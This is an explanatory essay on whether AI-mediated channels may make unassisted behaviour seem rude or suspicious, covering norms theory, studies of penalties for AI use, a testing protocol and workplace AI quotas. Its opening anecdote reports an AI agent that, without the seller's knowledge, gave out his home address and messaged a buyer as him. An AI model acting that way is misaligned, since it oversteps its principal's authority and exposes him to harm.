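# How AI-Mediated Channels Can Make Unassisted Social Behavior Seem Deviant

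## What it means for unassisted behavior to become deviant

People increasingly use AI systems to write, bargain, book and buy for them. As this becomes ordinary, doing the same things without AI may take on a different meaning. A hand-typed reply or a direct phone call could come to seem careless, rude or suspicious, or it could disappear because nobody is left to receive it. Whether either is happening to a given practice depends partly on how people behave and partly on what they believe about each other, and research on social norms has fairly exact terms for both.

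In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, listed a used keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and, as an experiment, let Muse, an AI agent Meta had launched that month, deal with the buyers. As Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, all without Robb's knowledge. A hypothetical second seller, Dana, uses no agent. She answers after work, with typos, and phones the buyer to settle the pickup. Most buyers in 2026 would not find that odd, but they might if nearly every other seller had an agent that replied within seconds in complete sentences.

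### Channels, practices and delegation

Robb's messages went through an AI-mediated channel, a route between people on which an AI system writes, changes, filters or carries out what one of them says or does. The idea goes back to *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020), which describes communication between people in which a computational agent works for one of them by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" toward some goal. Its examples range from spelling correction and Gmail's suggested replies to systems that might one day hold a whole conversation. It excludes email filters and news-feed ranking because a category that large would make a poor research framework. "AI-mediated channel" includes filters, because a filter that discards Dana's clumsy message affects her as much as an agent that polishes her competitor's. It also covers purchases and bookings.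 Asking a voice assistant about the weather fits neither definition, since the assistant isn't representing anyone to someone else.

An unassisted practice is something people do with or for one another without an AI system between them. Dana's phone call counts, even though a phone is a machine.

Delegation means letting an AI system act or decide on one's behalf, and it comes in degrees. Hancock and colleagues borrowed from economics the idea of a principal who gives some authority to an agent. With suggested replies, the principal keeps most of the control because she can pick, edit or ignore a suggestion. Robb had handed over nearly everything, and he found out that this included his address. A recent preprint, *The social consequences of AI delegation*, applies the idea to thinking as well as acting, since people may consult an AI system instead of an expert, a friend or their own judgment.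 It also acknowledges that evidence of actual delegation in this sense is uneven.

A channel can affect people who never use it. Gmail's early suggested replies tended to be cheerful ("sounds great!"), and in 2020 Hancock and colleagues conjectured that at Gmail's scale this could shift expectations about language even between people writing without the tool. If they were right, a reply of "ok" from someone who has never used the tool now seems a little colder than it used to, even though that person writes the same way as before.

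### Why a rare practice need not be a deviant one

Whether anyone holds Dana's habits against her depends on two beliefs that are easy to run together. A descriptive norm is what people believe most others do. An injunctive norm is what people believe most others approve or disapprove of. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, builds a fuller account on much the same distinction. On her account a social norm exists when people hold certain expectations and act on them:

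- Empirical expectations: they believe that a large enough part of the relevant group conforms.
- Normative expectations: they believe that a large enough part of the group thinks they ought to conform, and may sanction them if they don't.
- A conditional preference: they prefer to conform on condition that they hold both expectations.

The sanctions are informal and include both punishments (gossip, ridicule and ostracism) and rewards (praise and status). Normative expectations are beliefs about other people's beliefs, and Bicchieri predicts that when they conflict with a person's private view of the rule, the person will follow the expectations.

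People follow a convention because they expect others to follow it and want to coordinate with them. It doesn't require anyone to think that people ought to follow it. Bicchieri's example is greeting strangers, where a population might settle on bowing, shaking hands or pressing the palms together. In her model, everyone gets a payoff of 1 if they all follow the local custom. If one person departs from it, that person gets 0 and everyone else gets 1 − ε, where ε is close to zero. Because the departure barely affects the others, they have no reason to punish it.

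If agents became standard on Marketplace simply because they are convenient, Dana would be in that position. Her keyboard might take longer to sell. Some buyers might think her quaint. But her practice would only be rare. It would become deviant if others saw it as breaking an injunctive norm, and a shift in what most people do does not produce that by itself. (Real cases are messier than the model. Bicchieri grants that someone who ignores a convention may come across as uncouth, and the step from there to a sanction can be short. She also thinks people tend to slide from what is to what ought to be.)

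A convention moves toward being a norm when breaking it harms other people. In this respect, a sale between two parties differs from a custom in a crowd, and Bicchieri's second model fits the sale better. Two people must settle on a signaling code, Red or Blue. Matching on Red gives the first person a payoff of 1 and the second a payoff of 2, matching on Blue reverses these payoffs, and a mismatch gives both 0. Suppose they have settled on Red, which the first person likes less, and the second then switches to Blue. The first person's payoff drops to −1, because she has failed to communicate and had been putting up with a code she disliked. Bicchieri suggests that the pair might agree on a penalty for such lapses, which would lower the switcher's payoff from 0 to −2.

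Red can stand for "deal through agents". A buyer who never wanted an agent, but set one up because sellers seemed to expect it, gets a call from Dana during dinner. He went to the trouble of using an agent and was interrupted anyway, so he may well resent her. This is why it helps to ask who is burdened when someone keeps up an unassisted practice. For Bicchieri, even a penalty would not establish that a norm exists, because she looks at people's reasons for complying. Buyers and sellers who use agents because they want the deal to go smoothly are still following a convention, but a norm has formed if they would drop the agents if they didn't fear what others would think or do.

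The beliefs behind a norm can also be wrong. In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) showed representative samples of people AI tools that alter text, voice or video in personal communication. The 477 British participants rated other people's likelihood of using the tools at 3.73 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.80. Among 765 Americans, the figures were 71 and 40 out of 100. In a representative sample those averages ought to be close, so people were overestimating others' use, understating their own, or both. The surveys predate today's agents, and the gap may have changed since. Still, the results make it plausible that people could believe everyone delegates to AI well before that is true.

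People can make the same kind of error about what others approve of. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group dislike a norm, but each sees the others comply, takes the compliance for endorsement and keeps quiet. People might all let agents write to their friends, wish they didn't have to, and assume that their friends would be offended by a hand-typed note. Publishing how many people dislike the norm may not be enough to end this because, as Bicchieri points out, people must trust the information and also believe that others will change their behavior.

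### Four things that can happen to an old practice

Suppose most sellers do come to use agents. Dana's way of selling could then go in any of four directions.

- It coexists with the channel. Some people phone, some delegate, and nobody reads much into the choice.
- It becomes a valued mark of effort. An agent can send a hundred courteous messages at almost no cost to its owner, so a clumsy one may show that a person took the trouble. This only works while recipients can tell the difference. Hancock and colleagues raised the possibility that wording will lose its value as a clue to the sender once people know that AI shapes it, and an agent could easily add typos.
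- People stigmatize it. Buyers skip her listing, rate her badly or suspect a scam, because they think a considerate seller would have used an agent.
- It goes extinct. The skill, the partners or the disposition that the practice needs are gone, whether or not anyone disapproves of it.

Stigma would bring a non-use penalty, which is a worse judgment or outcome for someone because they did not use AI. Most of the direct evidence so far has found the opposite, a use penalty, which is a worse judgment or outcome for someone because they did use it. Stigma like Dana's is therefore a possibility to test for, and the evidence doesn't yet show that many people face it.

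Extinction is harder to notice because it needs no hostility. Meta's plans for shopping show one way it could happen. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, describes the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard that Meta is developing with partners including Shopify and Walmart. It would let a customer's agent deal with a business's agent, so nobody would need to browse a website. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects uneven adoption because some businesses are wary of giving up their customer relationships. But if enough businesses joined and then neglected their ordinary web pages, a person who preferred to shop unaided would have nowhere good to do it, even if no one thought worse of her for wanting to.

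These outcomes can also coexist. The same person might treasure a handwritten condolence letter and be annoyed by a handwritten invoice. Each outcome may develop gradually or suddenly. One possible process is tipping, in which each person who switches makes the next more likely to switch, until nearly everyone has. Phone calls could tip in this way, since every buyer who stops answering unknown numbers makes calling a little less worthwhile for sellers, and every seller who stops calling makes answering less worthwhile for buyers.

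A practice can also weaken because people lose their motive for it. Crowding out happens when a new incentive, rule or institution weakens a motive or an informal practice. Dana might have usually thrown in a spare cable and ten minutes of advice, but might lose the urge once an agent priced every part of the exchange.

### How much people delegate in late 2026

Personal agents are spreading quickly from a small base. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts after a month and a half. According to Osmonbekov, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on October 21 that a quarter of those people use it daily. Shopping is the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Not everyone with an account uses the agent regularly. Within weeks of the launch,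 The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported internal data showing that a little over 3 million people gave the agent at least one prompt a week. Account holders make up roughly 3 percent of the two countries' population, and daily users make up less than 1 percent.

OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can browse, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2, it extended them to subscribers paying $20 a month and to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

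AI use at work is much further along. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) analyzes a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American employees. The share using AI frequently (at least several times a week) rose from under 10 percent in 2023 to over 27 percent in the first quarter of 2026, while occasional use rose from about 10 to 21 percent. About half of employees were still in neither group. Since 2024, most of the growth has come from occasional users becoming frequent ones, with less from new adopters. The survey counts any use of AI at work, including analysis or coding that no colleague sees, so it overstates how much people communicate through AI. Its data also predate Muse and Dots.

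Bicchieri's expectations concern the *relevant* group, not the country, so the differences behind the averages matter for norms. About 60 percent of employees in technology and mathematics jobs use AI frequently, compared with 15 percent in hospitality, travel and food. The share is in the low 40s among senior leaders and the low 20s among staff without managerial duties. It is nearly 46 percent among those earning $180,000 or more and about 19 percent among those earning under $48,000. A software engineer who drafts everything without AI may already be in a minority on her team, while a hotel receptionist who does the same is behaving like nearly everyone she works with. If a norm against unassisted work forms, it will probably form in workplaces like the engineer's well before it forms in those like the receptionist's, and a national survey could miss it.

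### The order of the task

Anyone judging whether a practice is in trouble, and what to do about it, should first measure whom people actually disapprove of, because a penalty for using AI and a penalty for not using it call for opposite remedies. The next step is to find the cause, which may be opinion, a workplace rule, a software default or a motive that has faded. A survey of attitudes will not detect all of these. Knowing the cause makes it possible to forecast whether wider AI use would lead to stigma, extinction or neither.

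The next step is to choose which practices to protect, because many can fade without much harm. The ones that deserve effort support social resilience or oversight capacity. Social resilience is a community's ability to keep functioning and recover when systems it relies on fail. Oversight capacity is people's ability to notice, judge and correct what AI systems do without depending on those systems. The last step is to protect the chosen practices, and the method has to fit the cause. Telling buyers that their peers don't mind a phone call could reduce stigma, but it wouldn't help Dana if the buyers no longer had phones they answered.

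## How to measure whether people disapprove of AI users or of non-users

A researcher can't establish whether buyers would hold Dana's phone call against her just by asking them. Buyers may give whichever answer sounds more tolerant, and what they say about callers in general doesn't reliably predict whether they would skip her next listing. Researchers have mostly used four other methods, each of which misses something that another can measure.

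### What each method can detect

In a vignette experiment, participants read about a person or look at a piece of work, and the researcher randomly varies one detail, such as a line stating that the person used AI. If the work is otherwise identical, a difference in average ratings must come from that line. Vignettes are cheap to run, and most of the evidence comes from them. Their usual weakness is that participants know almost nothing about the person they are judging, so a label they might ignore in real life strongly affects their ratings.

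A less obvious drawback of holding the work constant is that it makes a study better at finding penalties for using AI than penalties for not using it. If AI makes replies faster and cleaner, someone who doesn't use it will send slower and rougher ones, and this is probably the main reason anyone would resent her. That reason disappears when both people in the study hand in the same work. This limitation affects how to interpret nearly all of the results below.

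The Krupka–Weber task is designed to measure the injunctive norm itself. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber introduced it in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013). Participants read about a situation and rate how socially appropriate each possible action is, and they earn money only if their rating matches the one other participants give most often. A participant who likes phone calls but thinks most people find them intrusive should therefore rate calling as inappropriate. This comes close to measuring what Bicchieri calls normative expectations, but it can't show whether those expectations are accurate. Under pluralistic ignorance, participants would give matching ratings and get paid even if hardly any of them privately held that view. Also asking for their private opinions, with no payment for matching, would show how far those opinions differ from the perceived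 norm.

Neither method shows whether anyone would act on their disapproval. Costly punishment games can test this by letting participants give up some of their own money to reduce another person's earnings. Some people reduce others' earnings for no apparent reason, though, so the researcher needs a comparison group to find out how many do. These games also don't record more ordinary sanctions, like not replying or choosing someone else.

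Field tests vary whether AI use is visible in a real job or marketplace. They are especially useful for showing how people act when they expect to be judged. But a worker who hides her AI use shows only that she expects a penalty, and she could be wrong.

With any of these methods, the result depends on the comparison. A researcher can compare an AI user with someone who got help from a colleague, someone who worked alone, or someone whose methods aren't mentioned. An experiment that makes only the last comparison can't show how people would react to someone who says, "I did this without AI".

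### How large the use penalty is

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with more than 4,400 participants, each described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025). In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or a conventional dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to say which tool they had used.

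The second experiment tested whether those fears were justified. Its 1,215 participants rated hypothetical employees who had received help from AI, from a human coworker or from nobody. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than those in either other group. The researchers varied the employee's age, gender and occupation across 384 versions of the description, and none of these made a difference. Because one group had no help, the experiment also tested directly for a non-use penalty, and participants rated the unaided employees more favorably than the AI users.

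Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran thirteen preregistered experiments on trust with over 5,000 people. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even when the person had supposedly used AI only for proofreading. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann warn that hiding AI use and being found out later reduces trust more than disclosing it does.

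People also pay AI users less. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) found this across 13 studies with 4,956 participants. Some participants set hypothetical pay, and others set real pay for gig workers. They cut pay because they thought AI users had put in less effort and done less of the core creative or intellectual work. Workers who did the creative part of the task themselves avoided most of the pay cut.

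The largest gap comes from studies by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and two colleagues, published in *The Leadership Quarterly*. According to Avi Blizovsky's (2026) Hebrew-language account on the science site Hayadan, five of the six studies were economic games in which participants decided whether to trust another person, with their own earnings at stake. In the other, academic advisers evaluated real work by graduate students. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes one experiment in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted employees who hadn't used AI 68% of the time and those who had 24% of the time.

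That 44-point gap is for a yes-or-no decision in one game, so it isn't comparable with a drop in average ratings and shouldn't be expected in every office. Sources also disagree about when the penalty applies. Tangermann writes that it holds even in workplaces that encourage AI. But Dolan (2026), in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*, makes an exception for companies whose policy explicitly encourages it, and Blizovsky explains that under such a policy the penalty shrinks until it is no longer statistically significant. A smaller penalty might still exist, which could explain the disagreement. Permission alone doesn't help, since supervisors penalized AI use even when it was allowed.

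In a field experiment for *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labor market, to categorize images with the help of AI recommendations. A human resources specialist would rate their results, and 30% of the workers would get an offer to repeat the job at double the pay. The specialist would see only the accuracy of some workers, but for others would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's recommendation.

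In Almog's study, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on AI was hidden, but in only 26.2% when it was visible. Switching less often lowered their accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. The workers knew that the specialist evaluating them had been told to judge only how accurate they would be in another session of the same AI-assisted task, so they had little reason to worry about looking lazy. They seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. When workers could choose which trait their public feedback would emphasize, the share choosing confidence in their own judgment more than doubled if the feedback would also reveal their AI use.

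Their fear was apparently well founded. Almog later had returning workers rate each other, and tied their pay to the future accuracy of the person they were matched with. Even though the raters had used the same AI themselves, they marked people down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer.

The penalty for using AI also depends on the task. Scott Claessens, Pierce Veitch and Jim Everett found that people judge AI use more harshly for social tasks than for practical ones like writing code or organizing schedules. In the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Everett explains that using AI for a task that binds people together makes the person seem to care less about it. Work email is both social and practical. *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025) describes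 research in which employees generally found AI-assisted messages polished, but saw managers who relied heavily on AI to write them as less sincere, caring and competent. Someone testing whether a practice is becoming deviant therefore can't rely on results from a different practice. These results suggest looking for any penalty for non-use first in practical tasks, where people disapprove less of AI.

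### Paying to punish AI users

Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would give up money to act on their disapproval. They first had British participants count emojis in five increasingly crowded grids, for a bonus of £0.20 per correct answer. A few participants had no access to AI. The others could press a button to see a large language model's answer, and the researchers used only grids that the model had solved correctly. The software recorded how many times each person in one group pressed the button, while people in another group reported this number themselves.

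A separate group of 491 people, recruited to be representative of the United Kingdom, then decided whether to reduce those workers' £1 bonuses. Each participant had £0.40 and could spend it to destroy £0.05 of a worker's bonus per penny, gaining nothing in return. Every worker they judged had answered all five grids correctly, so participants couldn't be punishing mistakes. Each participant made 13 decisions: one about a worker without access to AI, six about workers whose recorded use ranged from zero to five grids, and six about workers who had reported those same amounts. The researchers picked one of the 13 at random to carry out.

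Deciders destroyed 9.8% of the bonus, on average, when the worker had no access to AI. This is the baseline for the other figures:

| Grids solved with AI | Bonus destroyed, recorded use | Bonus destroyed, self-reported use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Workers who used the model on every grid lost about 36% of their bonus on average, 26 percentage points more than the baseline. Even one use raised the losses. Deciders varied widely in how much they punished workers who used AI on every grid. The median decider destroyed only 20% of the bonus, while some destroyed all of it. Destroying 36% of a bonus cost a decider only about £0.07, and the decision had a 1 in 13 chance of counting. The experiment therefore shows that many people would make a small sacrifice to penalize AI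 users, but it leaves open whether they would make a large one.

Emoji counting is an unusual task that probably makes AI use look bad, because it requires effort but hardly any skill or creativity. A worker who uses AI skips that effort, which is all the job consists of. Deciders who often used language models themselves increased their punishment less steeply as the worker's use rose. General comfort with technology made no detectable difference.

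The top row of the table concerns unassisted work. Deciders destroyed 9.7% of the bonus when the record showed that a worker hadn't used AI, and 11.5% when the worker only claimed not to have used it. The difference is statistically significant in the researchers' main model, but it is less than two percentage points, and people who claimed non-use didn't lose significantly more than people who never had access. Niszczota and Grützner describe a "double bind" in which people are punished for using AI and doubted when they don't, but in these results the penalty for using AI is much larger than the penalty for being doubted.

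It would also be misleading to treat the 11.5% as disapproval of unaided work, because workers with a verified record of doing everything themselves fared as well as anyone in the experiment. The most likely explanation for the extra losses is that deciders suspected some of the people who claimed not to have used AI of lying. If so, deciders penalized honest workers for AI use that never happened.

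### Why honest unaided work can be doubted

This kind of doubt can grow without any change in what people approve of. Let *p* be the share of people who used AI for some task, and let *q* be the share of those users who would deny it. If everyone who worked unaided says so, the chance that a person claiming non-use is telling the truth is

(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *p*) + *p* × *q*).

Suppose that 30% of AI users would deny using it and that all non-users tell the truth. When 30% of people use AI, a claim of non-use is true 89% of the time. When 90% use it, such a claim is true only 27% of the time, because users who lie outnumber non-users. Non-users are behaving exactly as before. Observers may admire unaided work as much as ever, but they have less reason to believe that any particular piece of work was unaided.

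Suspicion depends on what observers believe *p* to be. If they overestimate it, as Purcell and colleagues' surveys suggest they may, they will doubt honest non-users sooner than the facts warrant.

The value of *q* depends largely on the use penalty, since people have little reason to lie about AI use if nobody penalizes it. At present some do lie. Almog cites work by Ling, Kale and Imas which found that people under-report their AI use even in a university survey where little was at stake. If the penalty disappeared and only 2% of users still denied using AI, a claim of non-use would be true about 85% of the time, even if 90% of people used it. The credibility problem should therefore be worst in the middle of the transition, when most people use AI but many are still ashamed of it. Anyone who finds growing suspicion of unaided work should check whether false denials explain it before concluding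 that people have come to disapprove of unaided work.

Most everyday messages come with no claim about AI use, and recipients of these messages seem surprisingly trusting. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar (2025) asked people for their impressions of someone who had sent them a message. Participants thought much less of senders when they learned AI had written the message. But when nobody mentioned AI, their impressions were practically the same as when they knew a person had written it. This was true even though many participants had recently used AI for their own messages.

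Those results make it likely that people feel little doubt until the question of AI use comes up. Niszczota and Grützner acknowledge that their design raised it forcefully. Workers had to say whether they had used AI, and deciders saw claims of non-use alongside admissions. A person who writes her own condolence letter and doesn't mention AI may therefore attract less suspicion than one who adds "written without AI". As AI use becomes more familiar, recipients might start to wonder about it unprompted, so a current test would need a version in which nobody mentions AI.

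Proof removed the doubt, at least in the experiment, where software counted the button presses. Few people could produce such a record for an ordinary letter, and many wouldn't want to be monitored that closely.

### Where the use penalty disappears

If wider use were reversing the norm, the penalty for using AI would probably shrink first among people who use it a lot. Some good evidence of this comes from software engineering. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, report an experiment in which 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company rated identical Python code. The engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower when they believed the author had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

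Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) found in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* that the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. Cohen's *d*, the difference measured in standard deviations, was −0.46 among non-adopters and −0.02 among adopters, who made up 41% of the company's reviewers.

A simple extrapolation is useful here. If adoption at that company rose to 90% and both figures stayed the same, the average penalty would fall to about −0.06. Nobody would have changed their mind; there would just be fewer non-adopters. At 100% adoption, it would be −0.02. That is the floor, and it is still not a penalty for non-users. To get one, adopters would have to start thinking less of people who don't use AI, and these data give no sign of that. (The extrapolation could easily be wrong, since people who adopt early may have been more favorable to AI in the first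 place.)

Butler and colleagues studied a group in which using AI was already the norm. Between October 13 and November 10, 2025, they had 447 Microsoft software engineers review four short pieces of code. Of these engineers, 97.8% used AI to generate code and 81.2% used it to review code. Each piece was labeled as the work of either a junior or a very senior author, with a line stating either that AI had assisted or that "No AI was used in generating the code." The researchers shuffled the labels so that each piece of code appeared under all of them.

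The effect of the AI label on the author's perceived competence was −0.034 on a standardized scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to +0.061. Negative numbers mean that reviewers thought less of AI users. On this scale, the penalty in the Chinese company would be about −0.28, well outside the interval. Reviewers rated supposedly senior authors 0.178 higher for the same code, so they weren't judging the code alone.

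A positive number would mean that reviewers thought less of authors who didn't use AI. The upper end of the interval, +0.061, is the largest such effect that fits comfortably with the data, and it is about a fifth of the size of the use penalty in the Chinese company. The experiment therefore rules out a sizeable non-use penalty of this kind, even in a group where nearly everyone uses AI and the use penalty had disappeared.

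This result has several limitations. The study wasn't preregistered, and the researchers didn't check whether each participant had noticed the label. If many missed it, the estimate would be too close to zero, whether the true effect was positive or negative. Some did notice: among reviewers who wrote optional comments, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the label disclosed its use, compared with 7 of 236 when the label denied it. Because the code was identical, the study also didn't make anyone wait longer for an author who worked without AI.

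The label also applied to only one piece of code. Writing a single function by hand doesn't make an engineer stand out, but refusing to use AI at all may make them seem stubborn or slow to colleagues. The experiment didn't test reactions to that kind of refusal, and its data are from late 2025, before the current generation of agents. If engineers do penalize non-use, I expect the penalty to appear in how they judge people who habitually refuse AI before it appears in how they judge the code those people write.

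Familiarity with AI doesn't always remove the use penalty. Reimann says that in his and Schilke's experiments, trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. George Fox University (2026) also found that heavy users with a good understanding of AI were somewhat more open to trusting coworkers who used it, but still favored non-users in more scenarios. The Microsoft engineers may have differed because they shared a workplace where AI use was normal and were comfortable with others knowing about their own use. A frequent user elsewhere may still think that other people disapprove of AI. If so, the relevant variable is how normal AI use is in the group, and a person's own use is only a rough proxy for it.

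### The nearest thing to a non-use penalty

No experiment so far shows people disapproving of unaided work as such. The closest result is from Reif and colleagues' third experiment, in which 1,718 people acting as hiring managers chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never used it. The managers' pay depended on how well their candidate performed a visual task. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose the candidate who didn't use it either, but the more often managers used AI, the more likely they were to choose the daily user.

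Losing a job to an AI user leaves a candidate who never uses AI worse off, so those managers imposed something like a non-use penalty. It is much less clear whether they disapproved of non-users. A manager with money at stake might simply have expected the AI user to do better work, just as one might hire the candidate with the faster computer. The preference also depended on who was choosing, and there was no sign of a shared belief that people ought to use AI.

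Their fourth experiment had a similar result. In it, 1,006 participants evaluated candidates for manual tasks, such as taking notes by hand, and digital ones, such as sending personalized emails. For the digital tasks, participants rated regular AI users as slightly better suited than candidates who used conventional software like Microsoft Office. This is again a judgment about fitness for the job. But practical expectations can become moral ones, particularly if colleagues have to make up for a slower worker, so I would look to these two results for signs of an emerging norm.

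A follow-up study could fairly easily test whether managers favor the AI user because they expect better performance or because they disapprove of the non-user. If managers could see each candidate's past accuracy and speed, expected performance would no longer be a reason to favor the AI user. If they still preferred the AI user, that would be better evidence of disapproval.

### A protocol for testing one practice

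The following steps are one way to find out whether a particular practice is becoming deviant, using Dana's habit of settling pickups herself as the example.

1. Define the practice and choose the people whose opinion counts. For Dana, these are people who have recently bought something on Marketplace. A national sample would include many whose approval makes no difference to her.
2. Write an exchange between a buyer and a seller, and randomly vary the information about the seller. In one version an agent handled the exchange, in another the seller claims that she handled it herself, in a third the buyer has proof that she did, and in a fourth nobody mentions AI.
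3. Run the experiment once with identical messages and once with realistic ones, so that the unaided seller replies after work and makes typos. The difference between the two runs shows how much buyers mind the delay and the typos.
4. Ask buyers what they think of the seller. Then use the Krupka–Weber task to find out what they believe others think, and ask them to estimate how many sellers use agents.
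5. Give buyers a choice with consequences, such as which of two sellers to buy from with real money.
6. Record how much each buyer uses AI, and how common it is among the people they deal with. Report the results separately for heavy users, because an average over everyone could hide a non-use penalty among them.
7. Decide in advance how large a non-use penalty would have to be to matter, and collect enough data to rule it out if it doesn't exist. Butler and colleagues' 1,788 reviews gave them an interval about 0.19 standard units wide. A study with 100 participants would usually be unable to distinguish "no penalty" from a fairly serious one.

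The results could then point to quite different problems:

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Buyers prefer the unaided seller | A use penalty; her practice isn't stigmatized |
| Buyers prefer the agent only when the unaided seller is slower or makes typos | They dislike the inconvenience, which may or may not turn into a norm |
| Buyers prefer the agent even with identical messages, and the Krupka–Weber ratings call unaided selling inappropriate | A non-use penalty backed by an injunctive norm |
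| The Krupka–Weber ratings call it inappropriate, but private opinions don't | Pluralistic ignorance |
| Buyers trust proof of unaided selling but not a claim of it | Suspicion of hidden AI use |
| No difference, with a narrow interval | Neither penalty is large in this group |

Repeating the test about every six months with the same wording would be more useful than running one very elaborate round. If the penalty for using AI shrinks toward zero and stays there, that is compatible with people being free to sell with or without it. If the estimate passes zero and becomes a penalty for sellers like Dana, who don't use AI, the repeated rounds will show roughly when that happened and among which buyers it began.

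## How to find penalties for non-use in workplace rules and automated screening

Experiments have mostly found penalties for using AI, but a person can still lose pay, a promotion or a job interview for working without it, even if no colleague minds. A company may fine her because her recorded AI use is too low, or a screening program may rank her application below others that read more like the program's own output.

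### Four questions to ask about a rule or a program

These questions help to find such penalties, including ones that nobody intended.

- Who sets the default? A manager, a software vendor and a phone maker can each make the AI route the normal one, and each would have to be persuaded separately to change it.
- What does the rule or program count? It may count AI use directly, as a quota does, or something that AI use tends to improve, such as speed.
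- What happens to someone who doesn't comply? She might get a warning, a lower ranking or no reply at all. No reply is the hardest to notice.
- Does a human route remain? An appeal or a phone number counts only if a person answers and can change the outcome.

Suppose Marketplace ranked sellers by reply speed by default, with no reference to AI. Dana, who answers after work, would rank lower, and she probably couldn't appeal because the ranking would be accurate. She would face a non-use penalty even if every buyer liked her.

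### A quota of 200 queries a month

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on a workplace rule. It covers a large medical-device company in China that opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 non-production employees on March 1, 2025. They could use it to search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files, but only 14.8% tried it that month. On March 31, the chief executive's office ordered all non-production employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees would get a formal warning the first time they fell short and a fine of RMB 200, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they did so repeatedly.

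By the end of June, three months into a mandate with announced fines for non-use, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once and the other 41% had never used it. The company may have enforced the rule less strictly than it had announced, or many employees may have decided to accept the penalty.

Those who used the assistant mostly aimed for 200 queries a month. In a typical month, 12% of active users submitted exactly 200, and 95% submitted no more than 220. Each of the last workdays of the month accounted for 7–8% of the month's queries, compared with about 3% for each workday in the first half. Gong and colleagues used a language model to classify the text of every query by relevance to the employee's job, and checked a sample against human judgments. They found that 31% of queries were exact repeats or had nothing to do with work.

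The rule penalized a low question count, which is a poor measure of whether someone refuses to use AI. A salesperson who had only 50 real questions for the assistant would have broken the rule, even though a colleague could have satisfied it by pasting in one question 200 times.

After complaints that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters lowered the target to 100 in July. It announced the change in an informal memo, which some branches treated as binding while others waited for confirmation. Nineteen branches switched at once, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. This unplanned difference let the researchers compare employees under the two targets in the same month.

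The lower target reduced queries by about 29 per employee per month, or 30% of the average. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Work-related queries fell by fewer than three, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Among more than 500 sales employees, the only group with individual performance data, monthly sales rose by 7%. Before the switch, sales in the branches that switched had not been growing faster than in the other branches, and the result held when the researchers excluded any one of the eight branches with sales data.

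The likely explanation is that people had been spending working time filling the quota, although the data can't distinguish this from other explanations, such as better use of the assistant. Once the target fell, even employees who had tried the assistant voluntarily before the mandate used it less. Every branch started the mandate at the same time, so the study can't show how introducing it affected sales. It also doesn't show that a target of 100 is better than no target.

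### AI use in performance reviews

Performance reviews can create pressure similar to that of a written quota, but it is harder to find because much less of it is on paper. By July 2025, Shopify, Box and Duolingo expected employees to use AI, and more companies were making AI use part of their performance reviews, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No AI, no job* (2025). Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage* (2026) reports that Accenture told senior staff they would have to show "regular adoption" of AI tools to be promoted. Meta also considered AI use in reviews, according to Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026).

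It can be hard to tell whether such a penalty exists. Amazon denied requiring AI use when The Guardian reported that some workers felt judged on it, according to Ragan's *Amazon’s AI push runs into employee friction*. But one employee told the newsletter Big Technology that anyone who wrote documents without AI while teammates used it would end up in the performance management system "for failing to keep up". Both accounts could be true if a manager judges everyone by output and AI raises the output of most of the team, because a person working without AI would then fall behind even if no rule mentioned it.

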